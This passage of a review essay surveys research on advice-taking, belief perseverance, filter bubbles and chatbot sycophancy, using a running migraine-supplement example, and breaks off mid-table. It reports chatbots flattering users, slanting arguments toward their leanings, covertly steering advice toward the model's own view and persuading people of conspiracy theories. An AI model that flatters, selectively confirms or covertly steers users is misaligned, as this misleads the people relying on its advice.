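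Researchers give rounds in which the advice is close to the first estimate little or no influence on the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does this in two ways. One summary drops every round in which the advice was within five units of the first estimate. The main calculation for a single adviser in effect weights each round by the square of the distance between the two, so a round with a gap of 2 counts a hundredth as much as a round with a gap of 20. Both are reasonable ways to estimate *w*. But if memory makes an assistant agree with its user more often, a study that relied on the weight of advice would lose more of its data as the problem got worse.

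In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader measured both people's best guesses and the range of answers they considered possible. When a high-quality adviser largely agreed with them, people's best guesses hardly moved but their confidence rose significantly. For example, someone might keep an estimate of 100 but narrow the plausible range from 80–120 to 90–110. Some increase in confidence is justified when an independent adviser agrees, but people tend to be overconfident to begin with, so agreement can make their confidence less accurate even when the advice is good.

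In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) tested how people respond to advice selected because it agrees with them. Participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, saw three other people's estimates, and could then revise their own. According to passages quoted in *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a blog post about the experiment, participants read in a heading on half of the trials that the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100, and on the other half that they came from those closest to the participant's own.

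The second kind of advice shouldn't reassure anyone, because in a pool of 100, almost any opinion will be shared by someone. Yet participants became more confident only when the advisers were chosen to resemble them. They bet on their final answer in 58 percent of those trials and in 42 percent of the trials with random advisers, although the random advisers led to more accurate answers. This looks like correlation neglect, and it happened even though the heading always disclosed how the advisers had been selected.

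*Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity* (Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) found that participants' confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to their own estimate. Advisers chosen for their closeness to the participant also agree with one another, so the three-person consensus could otherwise have explained why people felt reassured. The study separated the two by adding a condition in which the advisers agreed with each other but not with the participant. A single assistant whose advice is close to the user's own view can therefore plausibly have the same effect.

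Agreement can also make later advice more persuasive. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021, reviewed in *Psychology of advisor choice*) compared advisers who were equally accurate but differed in how often they agreed with the participant. When participants received no feedback on the right answers, the advisers who agreed more often had more influence. Agreement is a reasonable sign of accuracy if the adviser is independent, because two people who are usually right will usually agree, but not if the adviser has copied the participant.

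For the migraine user, this could make *w* grow from session to session. Feedback on migraine treatments is poor, so an assistant that keeps agreeing might gain a reputation for good judgement and have few chances to lose it. The user would then give its agreement more weight, even if it agreed no more strongly than before. None of these experiments followed one adviser and one belief for long enough to test this.

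### Advice from chatbots

People's reasons for discounting a stranger's estimate may not apply to a chatbot, which can supply a page of arguments on request. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the arguments matter. In May 2023 they asked Americans whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, with or without an argument, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The researchers analysed answers from the 1,269 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice.

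When the advice was attributed to ChatGPT and included an argument, 70 percent of participants approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour, and 27 percent after advice against. Without the argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. Advice attributed to a moral adviser had a similar influence. The advice swayed participants even without reasons, perhaps because a recommendation offered a way out of an unpleasant choice. ChatGPT wrote the advice in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and later versions stopped taking sides on this dilemma. The experiment didn't record participants' judgements before they read the advice, so nobody can calculate a weight of advice or separate the people whom the advice contradicted from those it confirmed.

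In a November 2026 study, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before answering, one group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

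ChatGPT explicitly or implicitly affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47 percent. Participants rated ChatGPT as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more trustworthy and more convincing. With either kind of adviser, people who perceived more sycophancy tended to perceive less manipulation. Planned donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

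Equal averages could still hide opposite changes, if generous people gave more and others gave less. Maier and colleagues recorded an initial preference in the two advice groups, and it strongly predicted the final donation. But the group without advice gave only a final decision, so the study can't show whether people hold to their first plans more firmly after talking to a chatbot than they would have alone.

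The same study hints at how far a user can pull a model from its own answer. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. If the £30.40 that unadvised people chose is a fair stand-in for what users had in mind, the model moved about 90 percent of the way from its own answer to theirs, which would be a strong echo, with an *m* of roughly 0.9. The estimate is crude, because the model might suggest a moderate amount in any conversation, whatever the user had in mind.

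Other advice seems to follow the model's opinion more than the user's. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first establishes which side of a question the model picks when it has to choose, then compares its replies to users who lean opposite ways. In the paper's published examples of people asking what they should do, the replies favour the model's side whichever way the user leans, sometimes openly and sometimes covertly. Researchers who tested only users who already shared the model's opinion would mistake this for sycophancy. They need to include people on both sides of a question and see whether advice moves their opinions further apart.

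### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans for an experiment of this kind and gave each of them ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill or updating a probability. Others depended on the person's values or tastes, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to pay for two bags of coffee. They took the set from an earlier project by other economists to avoid choosing tasks that favoured one result.

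For each decision, participants first indicated which way they were leaning. The computer then randomly assigned them to decide at once, to talk to a chatbot for up to four minutes, or to talk to a more sycophantic version of it. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The baseline instructions imitated ChatGPT's style, and the more sycophantic version added an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Participants could edit a prewritten opening message that described the decision and their leaning to the chatbot.

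To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments for and against the choices and used another language model to identify which ones came up in each conversation. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. In each of the 30 tasks, the chatbot also agreed with and flattered users on average. Its slant was typical of the market, though 73.5 percent of the 102 other models tested were less sycophantic.

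They then compared the final choices of people who had started out leaning in opposite directions. To combine results measured in dollars, percentages and other units, they expressed each gap between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much choices varied among people who didn't chat.

| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups' final choices |
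|---|---|---|
| No chat | none | 1.03 standard deviations |
| Baseline chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its original size, and both groups contributed about equally to the narrowing. Of the 30 tasks, ten showed convergence that was at least marginally significant, and one, the coffee purchase, showed marginally significant divergence. The gap with the more sycophantic chatbot was statistically indistinguishable from the gap with no chat.

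Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 percent predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. Only 10 percent expected convergence as large as the actual effect, which was 0.13 standard deviations on the slightly different measure used for the survey. Most of those who predicted convergence expected the flattery to backfire, but the results suggest otherwise, since more flattery meant less convergence. The survey had asked about sycophancy first, which may have made the respondents more pessimistic.

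The most likely explanation is that even slanted advice contained information people lacked. More than a third of the baseline chatbot's arguments opposed the user's leaning. Users converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and, on tasks with a right answer, when it mentioned a number close to the correct one. On those tasks, talking to it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The links between conversation content and convergence are only correlations, because the researchers didn't assign facts at random. Frequent AI users converged more than others, which is consistent with people learning to allow for flattery, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

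The confidence results are also reassuring, given the effect of agreement in the calorie experiment. After talking to the baseline chatbot, people were more certain that their choice was close to the best one. But the conversation didn't significantly widen the gap between the two groups in how sure they were that the best answer lay above or below a fixed threshold. People seem to have become more confident in their revised choice, not in the direction they first leaned.

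The chatbot in this experiment had no long-term memory. It knew the user's leaning from the opening message, so each conversation resembled a single session in which an assistant had retrieved one relevant memory. Knowing a user's opinion didn't have to stop the chatbot from correcting it, and that result should carry over to assistants with long-term memory. The more sycophantic chatbot suggests what might happen if memory made the slant stronger. It raised opposing arguments and gave the right answer less often, and people stayed about where they would have been without advice, which resembles slowed correction compared with the baseline.

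Other features of memory could change the outcome. Participants had just seen the message that revealed their leaning, so they could guess why the chatbot sympathised with it, which is harder when an assistant draws on a remark from months ago. Every chatbot condition also included the user's leaning, so the experiment compares advice with no advice and can't isolate the effect of the chatbot's knowing what the user thought. Convergence showed no trend over the ten tasks, but each task was a new question in a new conversation, so nobody returned to the same question with a firmer opinion for the chatbot to take into account.

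### A trial that switches memory on and off

In *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, Thaler and Wang (2026) registered an experiment to isolate the effect of the assistant's knowledge of the user. They plan to recruit 1,000 participants. An AI will interview each participant for five minutes about President Trump's policies on trade and the economy, including whether they expect public approval of each to rise or fall. Participants will then estimate the probability that Trump's approval rating on each topic will rise over the next month, with a bonus of up to $2 to encourage honest estimates.

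About 200 participants make these forecasts alone, and the rest can consult an AI forecaster based on GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the forecaster can see a participant's interview is assigned at random, with about 392 people in each group. For about 16 others, their own choice between the two versions determines this instead. The forecaster searches the web before giving its first prediction, and the researchers also generate the prediction it would have made for the same person under the opposite memory setting.

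The first hypothesis is about the forecaster. Suppose that with memory off, it estimates a 45 percent chance that approval will rise, whoever the user is. If it estimates 52 percent with memory on for people who expect a rise, and 40 percent for people who expect a fall, the interviews have created a 12-point gap. Little of that gap could be warranted, because one person's hunch is almost no evidence about national opinion, especially for a forecaster that can look up the polls. This makes the topic a cleaner test than the migraine case, where the user's experience is relevant evidence.

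The second hypothesis is that memory also widens the gap between the participants' own final forecasts. Thaler and Wang will test whether people give the AI's prediction a different weight when the AI has seen their interview. If they give it the same weight, they are probably counting their own opinion twice, and a further analysis in log-odds will test directly for this double counting. The trial will also measure what people would pay for the memory feature, and compare the accuracy of forecasts made using AI with memory, using AI without memory, and without AI.

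The main comparisons leave out participants who don't click for the AI's help, which could distort the results. If people are more inclined to consult a forecaster that has information about their views, the two groups will no longer be fully comparable, despite random assignment. The form of memory also makes the hypothesized effect more likely to appear, because the forecaster receives the whole interview within minutes, with no extraction or retrieval step that could lose the relevant remark.

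The trial can detect a level effect and its influence on users but not mutual reinforcement, because each participant makes only one forecast per topic and the forecaster never learns how the person's belief changed. Thaler and Wang planned to run the sessions from 27 August to 30 September 2026. Their registry entry was last updated on 27 August and contains no results.

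## Experiments on why beliefs outlast their evidence

Suppose the migraine user learns in April that the supplement they took in March was only chalk because of a factory mistake. They no longer have evidence that the supplement works, so their confidence in it should return to where it was before March. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that it would fall only part of the way. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief survives after the person learns that the evidence for it was worthless. By April, an assistant may have stored the belief too, perhaps along with the user's reasons for it.

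### Theories without evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, reported two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. The researchers told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. They later admitted that the feedback had been random, and participants understood and accepted this. Those told they had done well still rated their ability more highly, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had done badly.

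In the second experiment, observers watched the session and overheard the researchers' admission, and they too kept their first impressions of the participants. Pride can't be the whole explanation, since the observers hadn't received scores themselves. Participants generally corrected their false views of their own ability when Ross and colleagues also explained belief perseverance to them.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, investigated why such beliefs persist. Stanford students read booklets about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including how each had answered questions about taking risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker in half of the booklets and the cautious one in the other half. Some students then learned that the evidence was fictitious and that chance had determined which version they read. Finally, all the students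 estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions.

In the first experiment, every student who read the cases also wrote a page explaining the pattern. These estimates differed between the two versions by about 53 percentage points among students who never learned the truth, and still by 37 points among those who did. The second experiment, with 60 students, varied whether they wrote an explanation. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often the students expected good firefighters than bad ones to take the risk.

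| Condition | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, never told the truth | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned the truth | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| No explanation, then learned the truth | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The remaining gap was nearly twice as large among students who had written an explanation as among those who hadn't. All the students who wrote an explanation later learned the truth, so writing may have strengthened the belief before that as well as protecting it afterwards.

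Anderson and colleagues argue that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. A student who had read about a successful risk-taker might imagine a firefighter going into a fire to save a family while a cautious colleague stands by. That story remains plausible after the student learns that the two case studies were invented. In the first experiment, students who had given a general reason like this held on to their beliefs more than those who had only restated the cases. In the second, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. One student warned the researchers that their experiment would fail, because nobody could be persuaded of the opposite relationship.

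Keeping some of the belief can be rational, because thinking about the cases might remind someone of a real consideration they had overlooked. But the two groups moved in opposite directions by chance, so they can't both have moved closer to the truth. The migraine user could be in a similar position. If they had decided in March that a stressful job was using up some mineral in their body, they would still have that theory after finding out about the chalk.

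A chatbot can supply theories like this on request, but the user's own may last longer. Davies (1997), in *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, found that people who came up with their own explanation held on to the discredited belief more than people who read one, even when the explanations they read were judged to be better. People who wrote their own also came up with fewer reasons against the belief. An assistant that asks "why do you think it worked?" might therefore entrench a belief more than one that volunteers a page of reasons.

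### Both sides read the same studies

Users also encounter evidence against beliefs whose original support still holds. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the classic experiment on this, choosing 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty from a survey of 151 Stanford students. Each student read two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, followed by criticisms of each.

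Both sides judged the study that agreed with them to be better conducted and more convincing, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. After seeing the same mixed evidence, supporters reported that their views had moved an average of 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against, on a scale from −8 to 8.

Partway through the experiment, however, when supporters had seen only the result of the study against deterrence, they said they had become 0.7 points less favourable to the death penalty. After reading the details and criticisms, they said the same study had made them 0.7 points more favourable. The details may have helped them explain the result away.

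In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment and got answers very similar to the original ones from 118 people who read the same mixed pair of studies. They disagree with the original interpretation of those answers because the first experiment had no comparison group. Their other participants read two studies in favour of deterrence, two against, or a combination that included inconclusive results. A later list of errata gives the total number of participants as 686.

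Comparing these randomly assigned groups reversed the conclusion. Both supporters and opponents believed in deterrence more strongly, by about one point on a seven-point scale, if they had read two studies for it instead of two against it. Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, although some were tiny. Earlier replications had also found no polarization when researchers measured attitudes before and after people read the evidence, instead of asking them how much their attitudes had changed.

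People can apparently dismiss a study as badly done and still move toward its conclusion. Researchers who ask users "did the assistant change your mind?" could therefore find polarization in the answers that isn't present in the users' actual beliefs.

Backfire effects, in which contrary evidence makes people surer of what they already believed, seem to occur sometimes. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, reported that people argued against arguments that conflicted with their views, uncritically accepted those that supported them and became more polarized, especially if their views were already strong. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* describes a similar effect with a chatbot that used only factual information but framed it around particular values. Some participants whose values it opposed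 reported becoming more committed to their original position.

But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that mixed evidence seldom made moderate views more extreme. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2025) write that backfire has rarely been observed in recent research, even on hot-button issues. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025), people who learned policy facts for and against their views became more moderate, and the change was still visible a month later.

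### Corrections that name the mistake

Corrections of false information usually work only in part. People often keep relying on a claim after learning it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. For example, jurors tend to be swayed by evidence that a judge has told them to disregard.

How much influence remains depends partly on how specific the correction is. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed 373 students a video of a theft, then asked some of them leading questions that contained false details. One question mentioned a woman's red jacket, but the jacket in the video was gray. About a week later, some students still reported the false details even though the researchers had told them about the deception. In a second study with 439 people, a fuller explanation eliminated the effect when it named and described the false details.

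Good corrections can also remove beliefs about a person's own past. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), 52 percent of participants had come to believe in an event that never happened to them. Right after the researchers explained the deception, 6.8 percent still believed in it, and three days later 8 percent did. False memories of the event faded more slowly than the belief. Likewise, in *Debriefing works* (2023), most people who still remembered a fake news story a week after it was corrected no longer believed it.

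These results suggest that telling the migraine user "the bottle you bought in March contained chalk" would help more than a general warning about supplements. The correction may also need repeating, because *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning* cites earlier work in which the effect of a refutation had worn off after a month.

### A guessing game with a chatbot

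In most of these experiments, the evidence people saw didn't depend on what they believed. A chatbot can fit its evidence to the user, and Batista and Griffiths tested what happens when it does in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They adapted a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, but it's easy to guess a narrower one, such as even numbers that increase by two.

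In each of the game's three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences. Each of the 557 participants played with one of five versions of the chatbot. If someone guessed "increases by two", the confirming version might offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess, and the disconfirming version might offer 2-8-14, which doesn't. Both sequences obey the true rule. A third version ignored the guess and took random even numbers from a prepared list. The default version had no instructions about how to choose sequences, and the agreeable version was instructed only to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically.

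| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the agreeable chatbot, 11.8 percent of users found the rule, a rate between the extremes. The default chatbot did not differ significantly from the one instructed to confirm the user's guess, either in how many users found the rule or in how confident they were. Random sequences led to about five times as many discoveries as the default chatbot. The smaller differences in discovery are less certain, and the one between the confirming and disconfirming versions could be due to chance.

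Participants also dropped out unevenly. About 16 percent of those who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with about 2 percent of those with the confirming chatbot. This can't explain the main result, because the random group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points even if all its missing members had stayed as confident as they began.

The default chatbot raised confidence by only about five points, while random examples cut it by 57. Most of the harm therefore came from slowed correction rather than amplification, because users didn't develop the doubts that random examples would have raised.

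Batista and Griffiths also give a mathematical argument that a perfectly rational learner would make the same mistake. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20. The broad rule, which accepts any three even numbers, allows 1,000 ordered sets, counting repeats. The narrow rule, which requires even numbers that increase by two, allows only eight of them. A random example would therefore be 8-10-12 one time in eight under the narrow rule and one time in 1,000 under the broad rule. A learner who takes 8-10-12 for a random example should multiply the odds on the narrow rule by 125. But the example isn't random, because the chatbot picked it to fit the learner's guess.

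In general, the learner starts with some data *d*₀ and names a hypothesis *h** with a probability equal to their belief in it. The chatbot then generates a new example *d*₁ as if *h** were true, and the learner updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over all the hypotheses that learners might name and all the examples they might see, the result for any hypothesis *h* is

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

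The two sides are equal because the chatbot's examples follow exactly the pattern that the learner's existing beliefs predict, so on average they give the learner no new information about the world.

Individual learners still become more certain. Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6, 100 people are each 80 percent sure of the narrow rule and 20 percent sure of the broad one. About 80 of them name the narrow rule, see a run of examples that fit it, and end up almost certain of it. The same happens to the other 20 with the broad rule. The group's average confidence in the narrow rule is still 80 percent, so the group as a whole has learned nothing.

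The puzzle is abstract, and participants had no reason to care about the answer. Beliefs about health or politics may be harder to shift in either direction. The experiment shows the effect selective examples can have, but because the chatbot learned each guess from the current conversation, it doesn't show whether a stored belief would lead an assistant to select them.

### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

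A chatbot can also use a person's reasons for a belief to argue against it. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received each person's account and argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

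This is nearly the opposite of the guessing game. The model knew the person's belief and their reasons for it, as an assistant with a detailed memory would, and used them to find the relevant counterevidence. An assistant that knows a user's reasons can make its corrections as specific as the ones that worked in the debriefing studies. In a 2025 follow-up, *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that the effect depended on the model's use of facts and evidence.

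Language models can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss theories that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief when instructed to argue for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when instructed to argue against it. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs.

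In these experiments, the researchers decided whether a false belief would be challenged. A user who asks an assistant how to fit the supplement into their morning routine hasn't asked for a debate, and the assistant may never start one. A successful correction also may not prepare the user for the next false claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports that users didn't gain a lasting ability to judge claims unaided.

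### When the assistant remembers the reasons

Forgetting may weaken a mistaken belief. By May, the migraine user might recall only vaguely why the supplement had seemed to work. But if the assistant stored the user's theory about stress and minerals in March, it can repeat it, and the user may take it for a second opinion. The experiments above make this plausible, but none of them tested it. Davies's results suggest that hearing the theory again would have less effect than working it out again, unless the reminder prompts the user to add new reasons of their own.

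A trial by Kuang, Tang and Weber (2026), *Polarization and Belief Entrenchment Through Memory*, will test part of this idea without AI. The researchers plan to recruit about 4,200 people, who will read 20 opinion headlines about a US policy and answer questions about it a day later. In one experiment, some participants will write about the headlines they remember that best fit their own view, others about those that least fit it, and the rest about something unrelated. If the first group ends up with firmer opinions, that would show that rehearsing one side of the evidence can entrench a belief even when everyone has read the same material. A second experiment will test whether a brief visual cue linked to the headlines has a similar effect.

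An inaccurate memory could change a belief as well as preserve one. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people for their opinions on political issues and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. They found that people's attitudes could change lastingly when they mistakenly believed they had held a view and invented reasons for it. An assistant that recorded "might try the supplement again" as "relies on the supplement" could conceivably have a similar effect if the user accepted the description and began to justify it.

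Memory could equally well preserve a correction. If refutations fade within a month, the user may also have half forgotten the chalk by May, and an assistant that had stored the discovery could remind them.

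## Studies of filter bubbles in search, feeds and chatbots

Concern about systems that reflect people's beliefs back to them is older than chatbots. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser warned that search engines and social networks had begun choosing content for each user based on what that user had clicked on before. A filter bubble is the narrower range of information the user sees as a result. If the migraine user had relied on a social network, each click on a post praising the supplement might have brought more such posts, until the user no longer saw the disappointing trials.

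Pariser's warning combines three claims that researchers can test separately: the system narrows what people see, people narrow it themselves by preferring material they agree with (which psychologists call selective exposure), and people's beliefs change as a result. Many studies of filter bubbles measure only what people see.

### Who does the narrowing

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) traced where news from the other political side dropped out before reaching the reader. It used six months of records for 10.1 million Americans who stated their politics on their profiles. A story counted as cross-cutting if most of the people who shared it had politics opposite to the reader's.

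If Facebook users had received news from random strangers, about 45 percent of what liberals saw and 40 percent of what conservatives saw would have been cross-cutting, meaning aligned with the opposing political side. Among the stories their friends shared, the figures were 24 percent for liberals and 35 percent for conservatives. Facebook's ranking then made liberals 8 percent less likely to see a cross-cutting story than one that matched their politics, and conservatives 5 percent less likely. Among the stories in their feeds, liberals were 6 percent less likely to click on a cross-cutting one, and conservatives 17 percent less likely.

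Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. This was true for conservatives, but among liberals the ranking had a slightly larger effect than the clicks. The two effects are also hard to separate, because the ranking depended partly on which sites a user had clicked on before. Facebook employed the researchers and funded the study, and their sample left out the large majority of users, who don't state their politics.

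Random assignment can separate the algorithm's effect from that of the user's own choices. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in early 2018. A random third received an offer to subscribe to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News, another third received an offer to subscribe to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and the rest received no offer. About half of those who received an offer subscribed to at least one outlet. A browser extension then recorded what Facebook showed a smaller group of participants.

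People saw fewer posts from the new outlets when these opposed their politics. Levy split the shortfall into parts with a simple product:

posts seen from an outlet = subscribed or not × outlet's share of the feed × total posts seen

The middle term, which Facebook's algorithm controls, accounted for the largest part. Even when people had agreed to follow an opposing outlet, the algorithm showed them less from it than from one that shared their views. People also accepted fewer opposing outlets, and they may have used Facebook less after being offered them, which would give the company a reason to filter. The filtering increased slightly over time, a weak form of drift, probably because the algorithm was responding to what people clicked.

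Levy found no such filtering in the group without an offer, whose feeds matched their views no more closely than the outlets they already followed. People who follow an opposing outlet unprompted probably want to read it, so their clicks keep it in the feed. The algorithm may mostly remove sources that users follow with little interest.

Neither study shows what people would have watched or read if they had left every choice to the algorithm. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested this with automated accounts that replayed the viewing histories of real people. For each of 125 histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed rules: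 play the top suggestion beside the current video, a random suggestion from that list, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated

role of preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what a rule-following bot watched

Under all three rules, bots that took YouTube's suggestions ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The gap hardly changed as viewing continued, so there was no sign that the suggestions became more extreme.

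These results don't show that personalisation makes people's viewing more moderate than it would otherwise be, because all four bots had personalised accounts and the real people had made some of their choices from YouTube's earlier suggestions. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce the viewing of borderline content and misinformation, so the results are weak evidence about the period when alarm was greatest. The bots also got through months of viewing in two or three days, which could have affected the suggestions.

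Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Their bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. After 30 to 40 moderate videos, far-right suggestions had essentially disappeared from the list beside the video, however long the earlier history was. On the homepage, some remained after 90 videos, and the partisan slant faded more slowly for the bots with the longer history. An assistant could be similarly inconsistent if its searches of recent chats reflected a user's new opinion while an old profile still described the previous one.

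### Whether beliefs follow

About two months after the offers, 17,635 of Levy's participants answered a second survey. The subscriptions had changed what they read. The two treatment groups visited news sites that differed in slant by 14 percent of the usual difference between liberals and conservatives. But the participants' opinions on political issues and politicians hadn't measurably changed.

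People who subscribed after being offered opposing outlets became slightly less hostile toward the other party than those who subscribed after being offered like-minded ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between their feelings for the two parties shrank by about one point. Estimates of how much that gap grew among Americans over the previous 20 years range from about 4 to 11 points.

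Levy also compared this experimental result with a simple correlation. Among participants who received no offer, those with more congenial feeds were more hostile to the other party, but the news seems to have caused only about a quarter to a third of that association. The rest presumably arose because hostile partisans choose congenial news. Chat logs could mislead researchers in the same way, because users whose opinions were already firm may get more agreeable answers.

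Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tried to shrink existing bubbles. Their work was part of a larger study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which academics conducted with the platforms' owner, Meta. In 2020, the median Facebook user got about half of their feed from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15 percent from ones with opposing politics. But only a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, and political content made up about 7 percent of what the median user saw.

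For three months, the researchers reduced like-minded content in the feeds of a randomly chosen group of their 23,377 participants. Such content made up 36 percent of this group's feeds, compared with 54 percent for the other participants. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Participants in this group also reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained, which suggests that they sought out such content to some degree.

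Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Levy found an effect half that size, so the two experiments don't conflict. Levy also added opposing news, while most of the replacement content in Nyhan and colleagues' 2020 experiment came from politically neutral sources.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that slanted video suggestions changed what people watched and for how long, but had little effect on their attitudes. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly picked the next from four suggestions. In the slanted version, three of the four suggestions usually took the same side as the video just watched, compared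 with two in the balanced version.

Liu and colleagues distinguish filter bubbles, in which a system keeps offering similar material, from "rabbit holes", in which the material becomes increasingly extreme. This resembles the distinction between a level effect and drift. Their fourth experiment compared sequences of videos that stayed equally extreme with sequences that became more extreme, and again found little effect on attitudes. They knew of only one study that had measured whether YouTube's real suggestions became more extreme as a user followed them, and it found a slight increase.

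Viewing sessions in these experiments lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable users. The Facebook experiments lasted longer, but many participants had probably been using the site for years and already had firm political opinions. Reducing like-minded posts for three months may not reverse the effects of seeing them for years, because people can keep a belief after they stop seeing the evidence that led to it. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce such posts instead of adding more, partly to limit ethical concerns. Their experiment therefore tested whether an existing filter bubble can be weakened, and it can't show whether a new one would form around someone with unsettled opinions.

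### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

Chatbots give people a new way to narrow the information they see, because users have to put their questions into words. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, sanctuary cities or student debt and then write a short essay. Some used a conventional search page and others used a chatbot running on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents for each topic.

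Sharma and colleagues measured selective questioning as the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view minus the share that favoured the opposite one. They scored the sentences in the essays similarly. In a second experiment, another 148 people used chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Positive numbers below mean a lean, or a change in attitude, toward the view the person already held.

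| Search system | Lean of queries | Lean of essay | Change in attitude (6-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional search | 1.5% | 35.4% | 0.03 |
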